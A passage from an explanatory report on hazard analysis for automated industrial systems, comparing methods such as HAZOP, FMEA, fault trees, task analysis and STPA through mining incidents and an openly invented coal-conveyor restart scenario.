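The best comparison comes from a mine in Western Australia that used both driverless and manned trucks. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), examined 998 safety incidents there, involving both kinds of truck. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* identifies the mine as BHP's Jimblebar and reports that the overall rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. The mining company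 Rio Tinto has likewise reported a tenfold difference in near-collisions between its driverless and manned sites.

The Jimblebar figure comes from one mine, and its before-and-after comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed there in four years. Rio Tinto's figure comes from a company presentation, and its driverless sites may differ from the others in layout or traffic. Both figures count incidents or near misses rather than injuries. Still, ordinary improvements at a mine are unlikely to explain all of a 90% fall, so driverless haul trucks probably do collide less often than manned ones.

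That result doesn't carry over to every kind of automation. Removing the driver from a truck removes the person most exposed to its crashes, but the operator of a continuous miner still stands a few steps from the machine. A mine can also have far fewer incidents than before and still have some that its old hazard analysis didn't cover. At Jimblebar, driverless trucks entered areas where people were working because drivers of light vehicles had forgotten to lock those areas in the system or had not locked them properly.

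The work of preventing collisions has also moved to controllers. One controller told a researcher that each controller looked after 25 trucks on average, and described the work as relentless. In several control rooms, another researcher saw controllers go six hours without a break because nobody was available to replace them. The trucks may collide less often partly because controllers are keeping up with this workload, and nobody could tell from incident rates how close they are to missing something.

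### How reviewers choose their cases

Reviews that gather many automation accidents help to show what kinds there are. The white paper examined 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia from January 2010 to May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a manned vehicle crossed into a truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten cases, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. Rain caused some of these, but in others a water cart had recently wetted the road or someone had overwatered it. Those were unmonitored interactions in the other direction, in which human work created a hazard for the machine. After one slide on an overwatered ramp, engineers found that the truck had operated as designed.

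The regulator published these 53 summaries to raise awareness in the industry, and they cover only incidents that mines reported. The number of driverless trucks also grew sharply over the period, reaching 706 in Australia by 2022. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 18 crossings without knowing how many hours the trucks worked and how many incidents went unreported.

The US *Remote control continuous mining machine crushing accident data study* covered a narrower set of cases. A committee formed for MSHA collected only accidents in which a remote-controlled continuous mining machine had crushed someone. Most had happened while people were moving the machine from one coal face to another. The victims were often experienced miners doing routine work, and many were new to the mine. Likewise, the man who died at Gateway Eagle had nine years' experience, had joined the mine that January, and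 was moving the machine to its next cut.

The pattern is useful for deciding which task to analyse first, but it doesn't prove that new employees run a greater risk. If half of all operators were new to their mine, they would make up about half of the victims even if being new made no difference. To show that new employees run a greater risk, the committee would have needed the same facts about operators who hadn't been crushed. The French review of 325 industrial accidents and the US word search for automation injuries have the same limitation, because both began with accidents or injuries.

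Some authors choose a few accidents to make a point. Hassall and colleagues introduce their comparison of methods with the water cart, Gateway Eagle, a welding robot that killed a worker in 2015, and a driverless train that set off in the wrong direction in 2019 and injured more than a dozen people. These examples show that automation can create new risks, as intended, but a reader who treats them as a representative sample will overestimate how often it does.

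Publication delays also bias the evidence towards older equipment. RAIB published its Cambrian report 26 months after the incident, and the NTSB published its Tempe report after 20 months. The officially investigated accidents described here all date from 2014 to 2019, so they are weak evidence about systems that companies have installed since.

### Hindsight and the hazards that cause no accident

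Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than did people who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

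The simultaneous return of the green markers on the Cambrian screen looks like an obvious warning to someone who has read the investigation. But for a signaller near the end of the evening's service, it was a detail of a routine restart, and no one had said that it mattered. Analysts have the same problem, because they have to choose where to look before anything has failed.

A fairer test is whether the analysis fell short of what people expected at the time. The Cambrian analysis did, because the European standard then in force required designers to look for single faults that could defeat a safeguard. RAIB's criticism therefore doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. The silent override at Gateway Eagle also broke an existing rule. The case against the water cart's mine is harder to judge, because WorkSafe WA calls the mine's procedures inadequate without describing them.

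Accident investigations cannot show how often hazard analysis succeeds, even if investigators judge each accident fairly. When analysts find a hazard and engineers remove it, there is usually no accident to investigate. Accident files therefore mostly record failures of analysis, however good the analysis was overall.

A little algebra makes this clearer. Let *d* be the share of a system's hazards that the analysis finds. Let *r* be the share of those identified hazards that remain dangerous anyway, as on the Cambrian line. If every remaining hazard is equally likely to cause an accident, the share of accidents that come from hazards missing from the analysis is:

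M = (1 − d) / [(1 − d) + d × r]

Suppose an analysis finds 90% of the hazards and 5% of those remain dangerous. Then M is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), so 69% of the accidents would come from hazards the analysis missed. Now suppose a much worse analysis finds only half of the hazards and 45% of those remain dangerous. M is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.225), which is also 69%.

An investigator who saw only the mix of accidents could not tell the two analyses apart. The second system would have five times as many dangerous hazards left, 72.5 per hundred against 14.5, and would probably have more accidents. But a system could also have a higher accident rate because it started with more hazards or ran for longer hours. To estimate *d*, a researcher would need a list of a system's hazards, including those that never hurt anyone, and accident files do not contain such a list.

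## What do equipment-based and task-based hazard analyses find, and what do they miss?

A hazard analysis is an attempt to write such a list before anybody gets hurt. Most established methods start from the equipment, and others start from the job. The choice matters for the conveyor because the automatic start is part of the equipment, while reaching into the chute is part of the job. Like the plant, the conveyor entries and scores in this section are invented.

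### Hazard identification workshops

A hazard identification workshop, or HAZID, is a structured discussion among people who know the plant. They start from a written scope. For the coal plant studied by Hassall and colleagues, the scope set out the people, locations, equipment, activities and time period to consider, what to leave out, and any known dangerous situations. The team then names a source of danger, describes an unwanted event, and records its causes and consequences. Finally, it rates the risk, chooses safeguards and decides who will be responsible for them.

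A team at the invented plant might write this row:

| Source of danger | Unwanted event | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor with power connected | Belt starts while someone is working on it | Control room starts it without telling the field | Belt catches the worker; one death | Permit; isolation and lock |

The row looks complete, so the team moves on. The team has missed the restart because nobody mentioned that workers clear blockages without isolating the belt.

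The range of causes is also too narrow. In the real workshop, participants attributed unrequested starts only to people's mistakes, such as faulty coding. The invented software is working as designed when it starts the belt, so engineers could address every cause the participants gave and leave the belt as dangerous as before.

The researchers had developed the real workshop's scope with industry participants beforehand. It already included the danger of failing to detect people who were troubleshooting, cleaning or maintaining equipment, and it listed unblocking as one of the jobs. The workshop therefore showed that participants could describe an unexpected start when the scope prompted them to. It is much less certain that they would have thought of it if the scope had covered only "conveyor operation".

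A similar workshop at the Kiruna iron mine in Sweden, where remotely supervised loaders drove themselves underground, found a hazard much like the restart. Tiusanen (2014), in *An approach for the assessment of safety risks*, a doctoral thesis on automated work machines, describes how two researchers and nine people from the mine, including machine operators, control-room operators and maintenance staff, spent four days looking for hazards. The group went through the routines of each shift and found 58 hazards, 46 of which could injure someone. In one, a support crew was still working in the production area when automatic operation began. In another, a loader tipped its ore into a shaft where maintenance was under way.

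The mining company said afterwards that this group's analysis should also have covered work on the machines themselves, such as finding faults in their control systems, because automation had created those tasks and they might bring new risks.

### HAZOP and its guide words

Engineers in the chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to search for hazards more systematically. The team needs a drawing of the system and a description of how each part should work. According to Teikari's *CORSICA Task 4.1 Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (2014), someone first divides the system into sections, then combines guide words (no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than) with parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. For example, "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". For each deviation, the team looks for consequences and causes,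 checks whether existing safeguards are adequate, and recommends changes if they are not. A full study usually takes several weeks.

A HAZOP of the conveyor would almost certainly cover a blocked chute:

| Section | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor from the storage bin | No flow of coal | Wet coal blocks the chute | Bin overflows | Field worker clears the chute; high bin level starts the belt | None |

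The safeguards column lists sending someone to clear the chute if it is blocked and starting the belt if the bin is full. Each response is sensible on its own, but starting the belt while someone is clearing the chute could kill them. The team misses this hazard because it uses the column to decide whether an overflow is under control, and two safeguards look better than one. To find the conflict, someone would have to ask whether both safeguards can safely operate at the same time.

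The standard guide words could also lead a team to the hazard. "As well as", applied to the material in the chute, means that something besides coal is there. People who work with coal will probably suggest rocks or scrap metal, but the guide word reveals the hazard only if someone suggests a person.

Software teams sometimes use longer guide phrases, such as "Function executes when trigger conditions are not satisfied", which Teikari lists. The conveyor's start function would pass this check because the bin was full. It would also pass a check for functions that run in the wrong operating mode, because the designers never defined a mode for "person at the belt".

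Lists of questions also reflect the concerns of the people who wrote them. Engineers on a Korean project to develop a digital system for shutting down nuclear reactors asked 20 questions about each of 19 software modules. Only one of the 20 mentioned an operator. That may be reasonable for software that shuts down a reactor, but if a coal plant used the same list, none of the questions would cover a worker in a chute.

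A more detailed analysis doesn't necessarily find more hazards to people. At Kiruna, Tiusanen took part in one HAZOP of 22 control-room tasks and another of 19 functions on board the loaders, in which the team examined individual signals. The control-room study produced 83 deviations, of which 13 could injure someone. The signal study produced 326, but the team considered only ten safety-critical, and most of the others concerned reliability. The studies covered different things, so the counts don't show which approach is better. The control-room study also found that a communication failure could leave different parts of the system with different records of the machine's status, a finding directly relevant to the conveyor.

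### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, the team begins with a list of components or functions. It asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure, and how the failure would affect the rest of the system. Many teams then rank the failures by giving each one three scores from 1 to 10:

risk number = severity × occurrence × detectability

A higher occurrence score means the failure happens more often. The detectability score is easy to misread because a 10 means people are very unlikely to detect the failure in time.

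| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt restarts with a person within reach; team assumes the operator is monitoring | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Belt restarts with a person within reach; team assumes no monitoring | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| Worn bearing stops the conveyor | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 |

If the team counts the remote operator as a monitor, the worn bearing scores 96 and the restart scores 60, so the maintenance budget goes to bearings. If it doesn't, the restart scores 200 and ranks first. The belt is equally dangerous in both cases, because only the team's belief about the operator, who has no camera on the chute, has changed.

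Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, warns that companies commonly make the mistake of assuming an operator will always be present, detect a problem and immediately do the right thing. An FMEA makes this assumption harder to see, because anyone who reads the ranking sees only the overall score of 60 and not the detection score of 3 that the team used to calculate it.

The occurrence score has the same weakness. A team that gives the restart a 2 is probably assuming that workers isolate the belt. If a field worker told them that the crew normally uses the local stop, they might raise the score to 6, which would make the risk number without monitoring 600. Real teams find likelihood hard to score even without such surprises. In the HAZOP of control-room tasks at Kiruna, the team gave up scoring likelihood because it had no failure statistics and almost every deviation seemed possible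 in normal operation.

Multiplying scores can also hide how bad an outcome is. Elsewhere in the Kiruna work, the teams multiplied severity by probability, each on a scale of 1 to 3. A death that could happen only in certain conditions scored 3 × 2 = 6, the same as a reportable injury that could happen in normal operation (2 × 3). Tiusanen concluded that the multiplication obscured severity. But the teams first estimated each risk as if there were no protective measures, which would help at the conveyor. An FMEA done this way would first score the restart at 200, without assuming that the operator was watching.

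All of this assumes that the table has a row for the restart. A team would naturally list the start function's failure as "starts when not required", caused by a false level signal. In the invented accident the start was required, so a careful team could analyse that failure thoroughly and never consider what happened. Teikari adds that engineers generally don't know the failure modes of software components and must rely on expert judgement to identify them.

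A team can find more hazards by listing people and software as components. Participants in Hassall and colleagues' coal-plant workshop did this and recorded unplanned start-ups caused by incorrect control-room commands. For software, they listed unforeseen interactions between pieces of code as a possible cause. They also wrote a row for people who enter the plant to take samples, noting that the plant might not be designed for entry and that these people might have no way to stop the equipment. That row resembles the conveyor case, although it concerns a different job.

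### Fault trees and the trouble with multiplying

A fault tree starts with the accident, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that every cause beneath it must be present, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. In Teikari's example, two pumps supply a tank, and either can supply enough water alone. The supply fails only if both pumps fail, and each can fail in four ways, so 16 pairs of causes lead to the top event.

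For the conveyor, the tree might look like this:

- The belt catches a worker (AND)
  - The worker's arms are in the chute
  - The belt has power
  - Something starts the belt (OR)
    - The bin fills and the software starts it
    - The operator starts it
    - A relay sticks

Unlike the HAZOP row, this fault tree puts all three conditions for the accident together. None of them has to be a failure. Despite their name, fault trees have a symbol for other events, such as a change in operating mode. A team would miss the restart if it listed only errors and broken parts under "something starts the belt" and left out the full bin because it is part of normal operation.

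People also use fault trees to estimate how likely an accident is. They often multiply the probabilities of events under an AND gate, which is correct if the events are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely. Suppose that nobody isolates the belt, that a worker is in the chute 1% of the time, and that the software wants to restart the belt 1% of the time. Multiplying gives:

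0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Both of the original figures may be accurate, but the answer is wrong, because the two events have a common cause. A blockage brings the worker to the chute, and it also stops coal leaving the bin, which then fills. The team needs to know how often the software wants to restart the belt while the worker is there. If that figure is 30%, the calculation becomes:

0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%

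This is thirty times higher, and means that 30% of restart demands would come while somebody was in the chute, instead of the 1% the team would expect if the events were independent. The Cambrian railway's signalling had a similar problem, because one software fault could defeat both the speed limits and the check on them.

Analysts have known for decades that tasks can depend on one another. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes a 1983 technique, developed for the US nuclear regulator, that includes a step for calculating this dependence. But an analyst can allow for a dependence only after noticing it. At the conveyor, that takes someone who knows both that a blockage fills the bin and who goes to clear it, and different people may know these two facts.

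### Starting from the task

Task analysis is the study of what a person has to do, physically and mentally, to achieve a goal. In hierarchical task analysis, the analyst divides the goal into steps, divides the steps further where necessary, and writes down the order in which they should happen. For the blocked chute, the official version might be:

1. Report the blockage to the control room.
2. Make the belt safe.
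   - 2.1 Get a permit.
   - 2.2 Press the local stop.
   - 2.3 Isolate the belt and lock the switch.
   - 2.4 Try to start the belt, to check that it cannot move.
3. Dig out the coal.
4. Return the belt to service.
   - 4.1 Make sure that people and tools are clear.
   - 4.2 Remove the lock.
   - 4.3 Tell the control room.

The team then applies human-error guide words to each step. Yang, Demichela and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-based performance assessment from fully manual to human-robot teaming*, a study of tank inspections, use a list that includes a missed action, an action at the wrong time or on the wrong object, an action out of sequence, and an observation that nobody makes. One row for the conveyor would be:

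| Step | Guide word | What the worker might do | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 Isolate the belt | Missed action | Press the local stop and start digging | Belt can start with the worker's arms in the chute | Supervisor checks isolation before issuing a permit |

This row describes the hazard well, but the team can fill in the effect only if someone knows that the belt can start by itself. A team of only field workers might write "none, because the belt has stopped". The task analysis won't reveal the mistake, because it lists the worker's steps, and filling the bin isn't one of them. The safeguard also has a gap, because a worker who skips isolation will probably skip the permit too, leaving the supervisor with nothing to check.

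Yang and colleagues add a column that would help with the first problem. In it, the analyst records which earlier step each step depends on, including steps that a machine carries out. In their example, an operator presses a button to start a robot only after seeing its indicator light, and the light comes on only after the operator has set the robot up. If the conveyor team also used the column to record anything that could change the equipment's state during a step, the team would have to mention the software next to "Dig out the coal".

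The study also gives each type of error a starting probability from earlier research, such as 3% for a missed action and 7% for a missed observation, and adjusts it for working conditions. These figures are a reasonable start for an action that a worker forgets, but they could be badly wrong for isolation at the invented plant, where the crew regularly skips it on purpose.

HSE distinguishes errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, usually by someone who means well and wants to get the job done. Violations are often a response to badly designed equipment or tasks. Reminding workers to isolate the belt might help the one who forgot, though HSE says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses. A reminder would do little for a crew that knows the rule and finds the walk to the switch room too long. A lockable switch beside the chute would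 help with both the error and the violation.

### Choosing which tasks to analyse

Few sites could analyse every job in this much detail, and HSE lists trying to do so as another pitfall because it misdirects effort. Safety-critical task analysis is a procedure for choosing the jobs that matter most. *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025), a presentation from UKOPA, the British pipeline operators' association, sets out the current steps. A company identifies and screens its critical tasks, breaks each one down, analyses possible human errors, reduces the risks, and follows up on the actions.

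While breaking down a task, the analyst does a "walk through, talk through", in which someone who does the job goes through it and explains each step. For the conveyor, this is probably the most useful part of any of these methods. At the chute, the analyst can ask where the isolating switch is and how often people walk to it, though the worker's answer will depend on whether they expect it to get them into trouble.

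But a task-based analysis can find the hazard in clearing the chute only if the analyst examines that job. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020) defines a safety-critical task as one in which human factors could cause or contribute to a major accident, or fail to reduce its effects. Its examples include loading liquefied gas into a road tanker and launching a lifeboat. A company that takes "major accident" to mean a fire, an explosion or a toxic release could screen out a two-minute cleaning job that might kill one person. The company could also miss the job earlier, when compiling its task list, if it worked from written procedures and had none for clearing a chute.

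HSE expects the depth of analysis to match the severity of the consequences if a task goes wrong. That rule would give the conveyor priority only if the person screening tasks already knew that clearing the chute could be fatal. Screening therefore depends on some of the knowledge that the analysis is supposed to produce.

### How people might decide in practice

Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) is a way of studying decisions without assuming that people follow the procedure. The team first lists what people need to know to tell whether the situation is safe. It then considers seven strategies someone might use to decide what to do, and whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate each one. Tolerating a strategy means accepting that people will use it, which is sensible only if the design keeps them safe when they do.

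| Strategy | What the worker might do at the blocked chute | The design should |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Leave the blockage for the next shift | Prevent it |
| Intuition | Press the stop and reach in without thinking | Tolerate it |
| Arbitrary choice | Isolate the wrong conveyor in a hurry | Prevent it |
| Imitation | Use only the local stop, as the rest of the crew does | Tolerate it |
| Response to cues | See that the belt is still and start digging | Tolerate it |
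| Compliance | Get a permit, then isolate and lock the belt | Promote it |
| Analytical reasoning | Ask for the bin level and work out how much time is left | Tolerate it |

In five of these cases (intuition, arbitrary choice, imitation, response to cues and analytical reasoning), the worker reaches into a belt that still has power. A power cut-off on the chute hatch would protect the worker in all five, so the team doesn't have to predict which one will occur.

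The coal-plant workshop run by Hassall and colleagues shows how such an analysis can be left incomplete. The agenda allowed 75 minutes for SAfER, and the participants ran out of time after completing rows for only avoidance, intuition and arbitrary choice. They left imitation, response to cues, compliance and analytical reasoning blank. The crew's habit of using the local stop would have fitted best under imitation, so a team at the invented plant working through the list at the same speed could have stopped just before reaching it.

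The rows they did complete were practical. Under arbitrary choice, they described a new worker who goes to the wrong machine, partly because he doesn't want to sound stupid by asking, and then works on equipment that is still live. They suggested clearer labels, different colours for twin systems, and a record in the control system of what should be isolated, so the control room could check. The record would give the conveyor's operator some of the missing feedback, but only if someone had entered the job, so the operator still wouldn't know about a worker who skipped the permit.

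### Activities that overlap

The team uses a simultaneous-operations matrix to record whether each pair of activities may overlap and under what conditions. The rows of the plant's matrix could list the work people do at the belt, and the columns could list what the equipment or another crew might be doing.

| | Automatic start enabled | Another crew testing the belt | Loader filling the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
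| **Clearing the chute, local stop only** | Not allowed: belt can start | Not allowed: the test moves the belt | Not allowed: a full bin triggers a start |
| **Clearing the chute, belt isolated** | Allowed: lock prevents a start | Not allowed until the clearing crew removes its lock | Allowed until the bin is nearly full |
| **Hosing down outside the guards** | Allowed | Allowed after a warning | Allowed |

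"Clearing the chute" has two rows, one for each state of the belt, because the restart depends on three things and each cell compares only two.

The team can also leave the hazard out by copying its rows from the permit system, which omits clearing with the local stop because workers don't request permits for it. The automatic start is easy to forget because it is a setting the plant is in nearly all the time, not a job that somebody goes out to do.

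Participants in the coal-plant workshop described such overlaps. A driverless truck could tip ore into a bin without the plant's permission while people were working underneath. One cause they gave was that too few people from the plant had taken part in the risk assessment. They also worried that someone might reconnect equipment without telling all the groups working on it.

Even when a cell is marked "not allowed", the plant still needs a way to detect that the two activities are happening at once, such as a hatch switch that also alerts the control room. For each forbidden pair, the team should record who or what will detect the overlap, and a blank entry means that the interaction is unmonitored.

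### Can a good team make up for the method?

Critics argue that the traditional methods find only failures. Hassall and colleagues write that engineers developed these methods decades ago and did not design them for systems of people and software in which accidents can happen without any component failing. Defenders can reply that teams are free to add interactions to the scope and adapt the guide words.

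Redmill and colleagues held that a HAZOP team can explore what people do as well as what equipment does if it reinterprets the guide words. Tiusanen cites their work and found that the experience at Kiruna supported it. The workshop group there identified the hazard of people still being at work when automatic operation begins, using little more than brainstorming, a checklist and descriptions of the shifts. The researchers had prepared prompts for the group, including operator errors that cause an unexpected start and misunderstandings about work procedures.

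In later work on another mining project, he replaced the HAZOP of operators' tasks with an operating hazard analysis, in which the team looked more closely at procedures, communication and human error. He describes HAZOP as limited to the system's "designed, intended use", which does not include digging out a chute with only the local stop pressed. A team could still add that case, but it would be going beyond the method's scope.

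*A Review of Hazard Identification Techniques for Autonomous Operations in Norwegian Aquaculture* (Yang, Utne and Thieme, 2018) found that earlier work on remotely operated and autonomous underwater vehicles had concentrated on technical hazards. It lists hazards separately for each mode of a vehicle that inspects fish-farm nets. When a pilot steers the vehicle, the hazards include mishandling the cable. When it holds its own position, the pilot may take over too early or too late. When it follows the net by itself, the pilot may fail to notice an emergency. A conveyor team could list hazards separately for "running", "stopped, available" and "isolated", and would then have to consider who might be near a belt that is stopped but available.

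The reply to the critics is right about what these methods allow, but the methods don't guarantee the conditions needed for a good result. The scope has to include jobs that people do when the plant isn't running normally. The team has to include someone who does those jobs and feels able to describe them honestly, and someone who knows when the software can act by itself. The team should assess the hazard before giving credit for any safeguard, and should have enough time to finish.

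Suppose a conveyor team meets all of these conditions except that the field worker is off sick. When the others reach the prompt "as well as coal", they suggest rocks and scrap metal and recommend a magnet. The developers of STPA tried to make the search for hazards depend less on who attends by having analysts examine every command in the system, including those the equipment carries out correctly.

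## How can an analysis find hazards when nothing has failed?

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed the method from the idea that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part is only one way for that to happen. As she writes in *An STPA Primer* (2013), software can be perfectly reliable and meet every requirement, yet still be unsafe if the required behaviour is unsafe.

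An STPA has four steps. The analysts define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who controls what, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one.

### Losses, hazards and controllers

At the invented coal plant, the analysts might list three losses: death or injury (L-1), damage to equipment (L-2) and lost production (L-3). They then write down the states of the plant that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards, describing the whole system and not its parts, and avoiding the word "unsafe", which adds no information. Two hazards are enough here:

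- H-1: Machinery moves, or is free to start, while someone is within reach of it. [L-1]
- H-2: Coal builds up beyond what the plant can hold. [L-1, L-2, L-3]

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that machinery must not move or be free to start while someone is within reach. Because H-1 doesn't specify a blockage, button or bin, it covers both a worker who clears a chute and one who reaches in for a dropped glove, which nobody would have thought to put in a list of jobs.

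Next, the analysts draw the control structure. Controllers go at the top and equipment at the bottom, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. In words, the plant's diagram would contain the following:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Field worker | Issue permit; close permit | Permit requests and sign-offs |
| Remote operator | Control software | Start belt; stop belt; enable automatic start; inhibit automatic start | Belt status; bin level; alarms |
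| Control software | Conveyor | Start belt; stop belt | Belt status; bin level |
| Field worker | Conveyor | Local stop; isolate; reconnect | Sight and sound of the belt |

The software and the field worker both control the conveyor, but no arrow in the diagram connects them. Leveson and Thomas write that drawing the diagram can make some flaws "painfully obvious", such as a component that receives conflicting commands from several controllers and can't detect the conflict. The analysts don't assume that anyone follows the commands the arrows represent. The arrow from the supervisor to the field worker means only that the plant has a permit system.

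Analysts can also miss a hazard at this step. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse diagram, for example by treating two or three pilots as one "flight crew". If an analyst grouped the operator, supervisor and field worker as "plant staff", the diagram would hide the problem, because the staff as a group know both that someone is in the chute and that the bin is filling. An analyst who drew the three people separately might notice that no one person knows both.

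In her MIT thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, Harrington (2025) accepts that no such model is ever complete. Analysts miss unsafe interactions if the diagram has too little detail, and cannot understand it if it has too much. She advises using different levels of detail for different questions. This is sensible, but two competent analysts could still draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect, because an analyst who labels a command as feedback will examine it later as feedback. This covers mislabelled arrows, but not arrows or people missing from the diagram.

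They also concede that the diagram doesn't usually show physical closeness. This is a serious limitation for the conveyor, since a worker's arms in a chute are neither a command nor feedback. The analysts have to account for that danger through H-1 and the situations they consider for each command.

### Four ways for "start belt" to be unsafe

A controller can cause a hazard by not giving a command, by giving it in the wrong situation, at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by applying it for the wrong length of time. Duration matters only for commands that last, such as a signal that the software might switch on to start the belt and keep on for as long as the belt should run.

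| Kind | What the control software does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not give "start belt" when the bin is nearly full and nobody is within reach | H-2 |
| Given | Gives "start belt" while a worker is reaching into the chute | H-1 |
| Given | Gives "start belt" while the next conveyor down the line is still | H-2 |
| Wrong time or order | Gives "start belt" too late to stop the bin overflowing | H-2 |
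| Wrong time or order | Gives "start belt" before people near the belt have had time to step back | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | Ends the signal before the bin has drained to a safe level | H-2 |
| Wrong duration | Keeps the signal on after a worker presses the local stop, so the belt moves when the worker releases the button | H-1 |

In the invented accident, the equipment starts while a worker is reaching into the chute. But because the signal stays on after a local stop, the same worker could be injured even if the bin never fills.

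Each entry has to include the situation that makes the command unsafe, because designers would never have included a command that was always dangerous. The entry must describe the actual situation, not the controller's model of it. "When the software has wrongly registered the chute as clear" would be a cause of the unsafe command, and analysts look for causes in the next step.

At this stage, the analysts don't rely on safeguards. They list the start with a worker in the chute even though a rule requires isolation, because in the worst case nobody has followed the rule. A HAZOP or FMEA team could leave out the same hazard by assuming that workers had isolated the belt or that the operator was watching. Leveson and Thomas cite a study by the United Auto Workers, an American union, that attributed 83 of 414 deaths among the union's members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate procedures for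 locking off machines. The study doesn't show how often isolation fails, since nobody counted the jobs on which it worked, but it is a good reason not to assume that workers have isolated a machine.

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete". That claim is plausible for a single command, but nobody can prove that a list of situations is complete. An analyst who never thinks of a worker in the chute can fill in every row of the table and still miss the accident.

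Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, tried to make this part more systematic, having found that people had been applying STPA without a rigorous procedure. His approach divides each situation into variables with a fixed set of values. The analyst then checks whether giving the command would be hazardous in each combination, and whether withholding it would be. For a belt that nobody has isolated, two variables give four combinations:

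| Person within reach? | Bin nearly full? | Giving "start belt" | Not giving "start belt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe | Safe |
| No | Yes | Safe | Hazard: overflow |
| Yes | No | Hazard: injury | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Hazard: injury | Hazard: overflow |

If someone is within reach and the bin is nearly full, the software has no safe way to use this command. Starting would endanger the worker, but simply prohibiting the start would let the bin overflow. The same blockage causes both conditions, so the combination is not a rare coincidence. The plant needs another command for this situation, such as one that stops coal from entering the bin.

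These tables grow quickly. Three yes-or-no variables give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. Thomas proposed rules and software for generating and simplifying larger tables, but an analyst still has to think to include "person within reach" as a variable.

### Tracing the start to a missing signal

The analysts now work backwards from each unsafe command to explain why a controller would give it. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a controller's process model can go wrong. The controller may receive incorrect feedback, misinterpret or ignore correct feedback, receive it late or not at all, or need feedback that does not exist.

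At the conveyor, the bin level and belt status were correct, and both reached the software on time. But the software's process model contained only the bin level, the state of the belt and any faults. It had no entry for a person, and no sensor that could have supplied one, so the necessary feedback did not exist. The analysts could write the scenario like this:

*A worker clears the chute after pressing only the local stop. The bin fills, and the software gives "start belt" because the belt is available. The software has no input showing whether anyone is within reach, so it responds as it would if the chute were empty. The belt catches the worker. [H-1, L-1]*

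Leveson and Thomas insist on a full scenario because analysts who list single causes, such as "level sensor fails", are effectively doing an FMEA and can overlook how several factors combine.

The plant did have part of the missing information. Someone has to stand beside the belt to press the local stop, so pressing it is good evidence that a person is there. The software discarded that evidence by recording the result as "stopped, available", the same status it gives a belt that has stopped at the end of a routine sequence.

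The analysts can then write requirements:

- R-1: The software must not give "start belt" while anyone is within reach of the belt.
- R-2: The software must receive a signal showing whether anyone is within reach, and must treat a lost signal as meaning that someone is.
- R-3: After a local stop, the belt must be unable to start until someone standing beside it has reset it.
- R-4: If the bin is nearly full and the belt cannot start, the software must stop the feed to the bin.

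R-2 removes the gap in feedback. Without it, the software could not follow R-1, because it could not detect when to hold back. R-2 doesn't specify a device, since Leveson and Thomas warn that choosing a solution too early can rule out better ones. A switch on the chute hatch would detect a worker who opens it to dig, but not somebody leaning over the belt from the other side, so the plant would need more than the switch to meet R-2.

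New safeguards need the same analysis. Harrington describes a newer procedure of Thomas's, in which analysts write four kinds of scenario for each unsafe command. Suppose that the plant has fitted the hatch switch and connected it to the software:

- The controller has correct information but acts unsafely. The switch shows an open hatch, but the software starts the belt because its programmers gave a full bin priority.
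- The controller has inadequate information. A worker has taped the switch down, so the software registers a closed hatch.
- The controller acts safely, but the equipment receives an unsafe command. The software sends no start signal, but a stuck relay supplies power to the motor.
- The equipment receives no unsafe command but behaves as if it had. The motor has no power, but the weight of wet coal drags a sloping belt downhill.

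The sloping belt could injure even a worker who had isolated the power, so the plant would also need a way to hold the belt still.

The team that reviewed the aircraft manufacturer's automated vehicles used STPA. Leveson and Thomas report that the team's list of hazards included a drive command given after a person had started handling parts that would move. This is nearly the same as the conveyor hazard. The team also found that the motors gave the vehicle's controller no feedback about force. If the vehicle hit something the scanners could not see, it would keep pushing at full force until the operator changed the command. The team considered adding force feedback as a second control.

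That analysis took about 300 hours over three weeks, with only two group meetings of less than three hours each. The rest was one-to-one or small-group discussion and work by the facilitator. An STPA of the conveyor would also be long. The conveyor's 11 commands and four kinds of unsafe action give 44 combinations. If each combination produced one unsafe action, and each action produced four scenarios, someone would have to read 176 scenarios. Every scenario traces back to a loss, so the team can start with those that could kill someone, but it still has to write the others before it can rank them.

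### What people believed, and why

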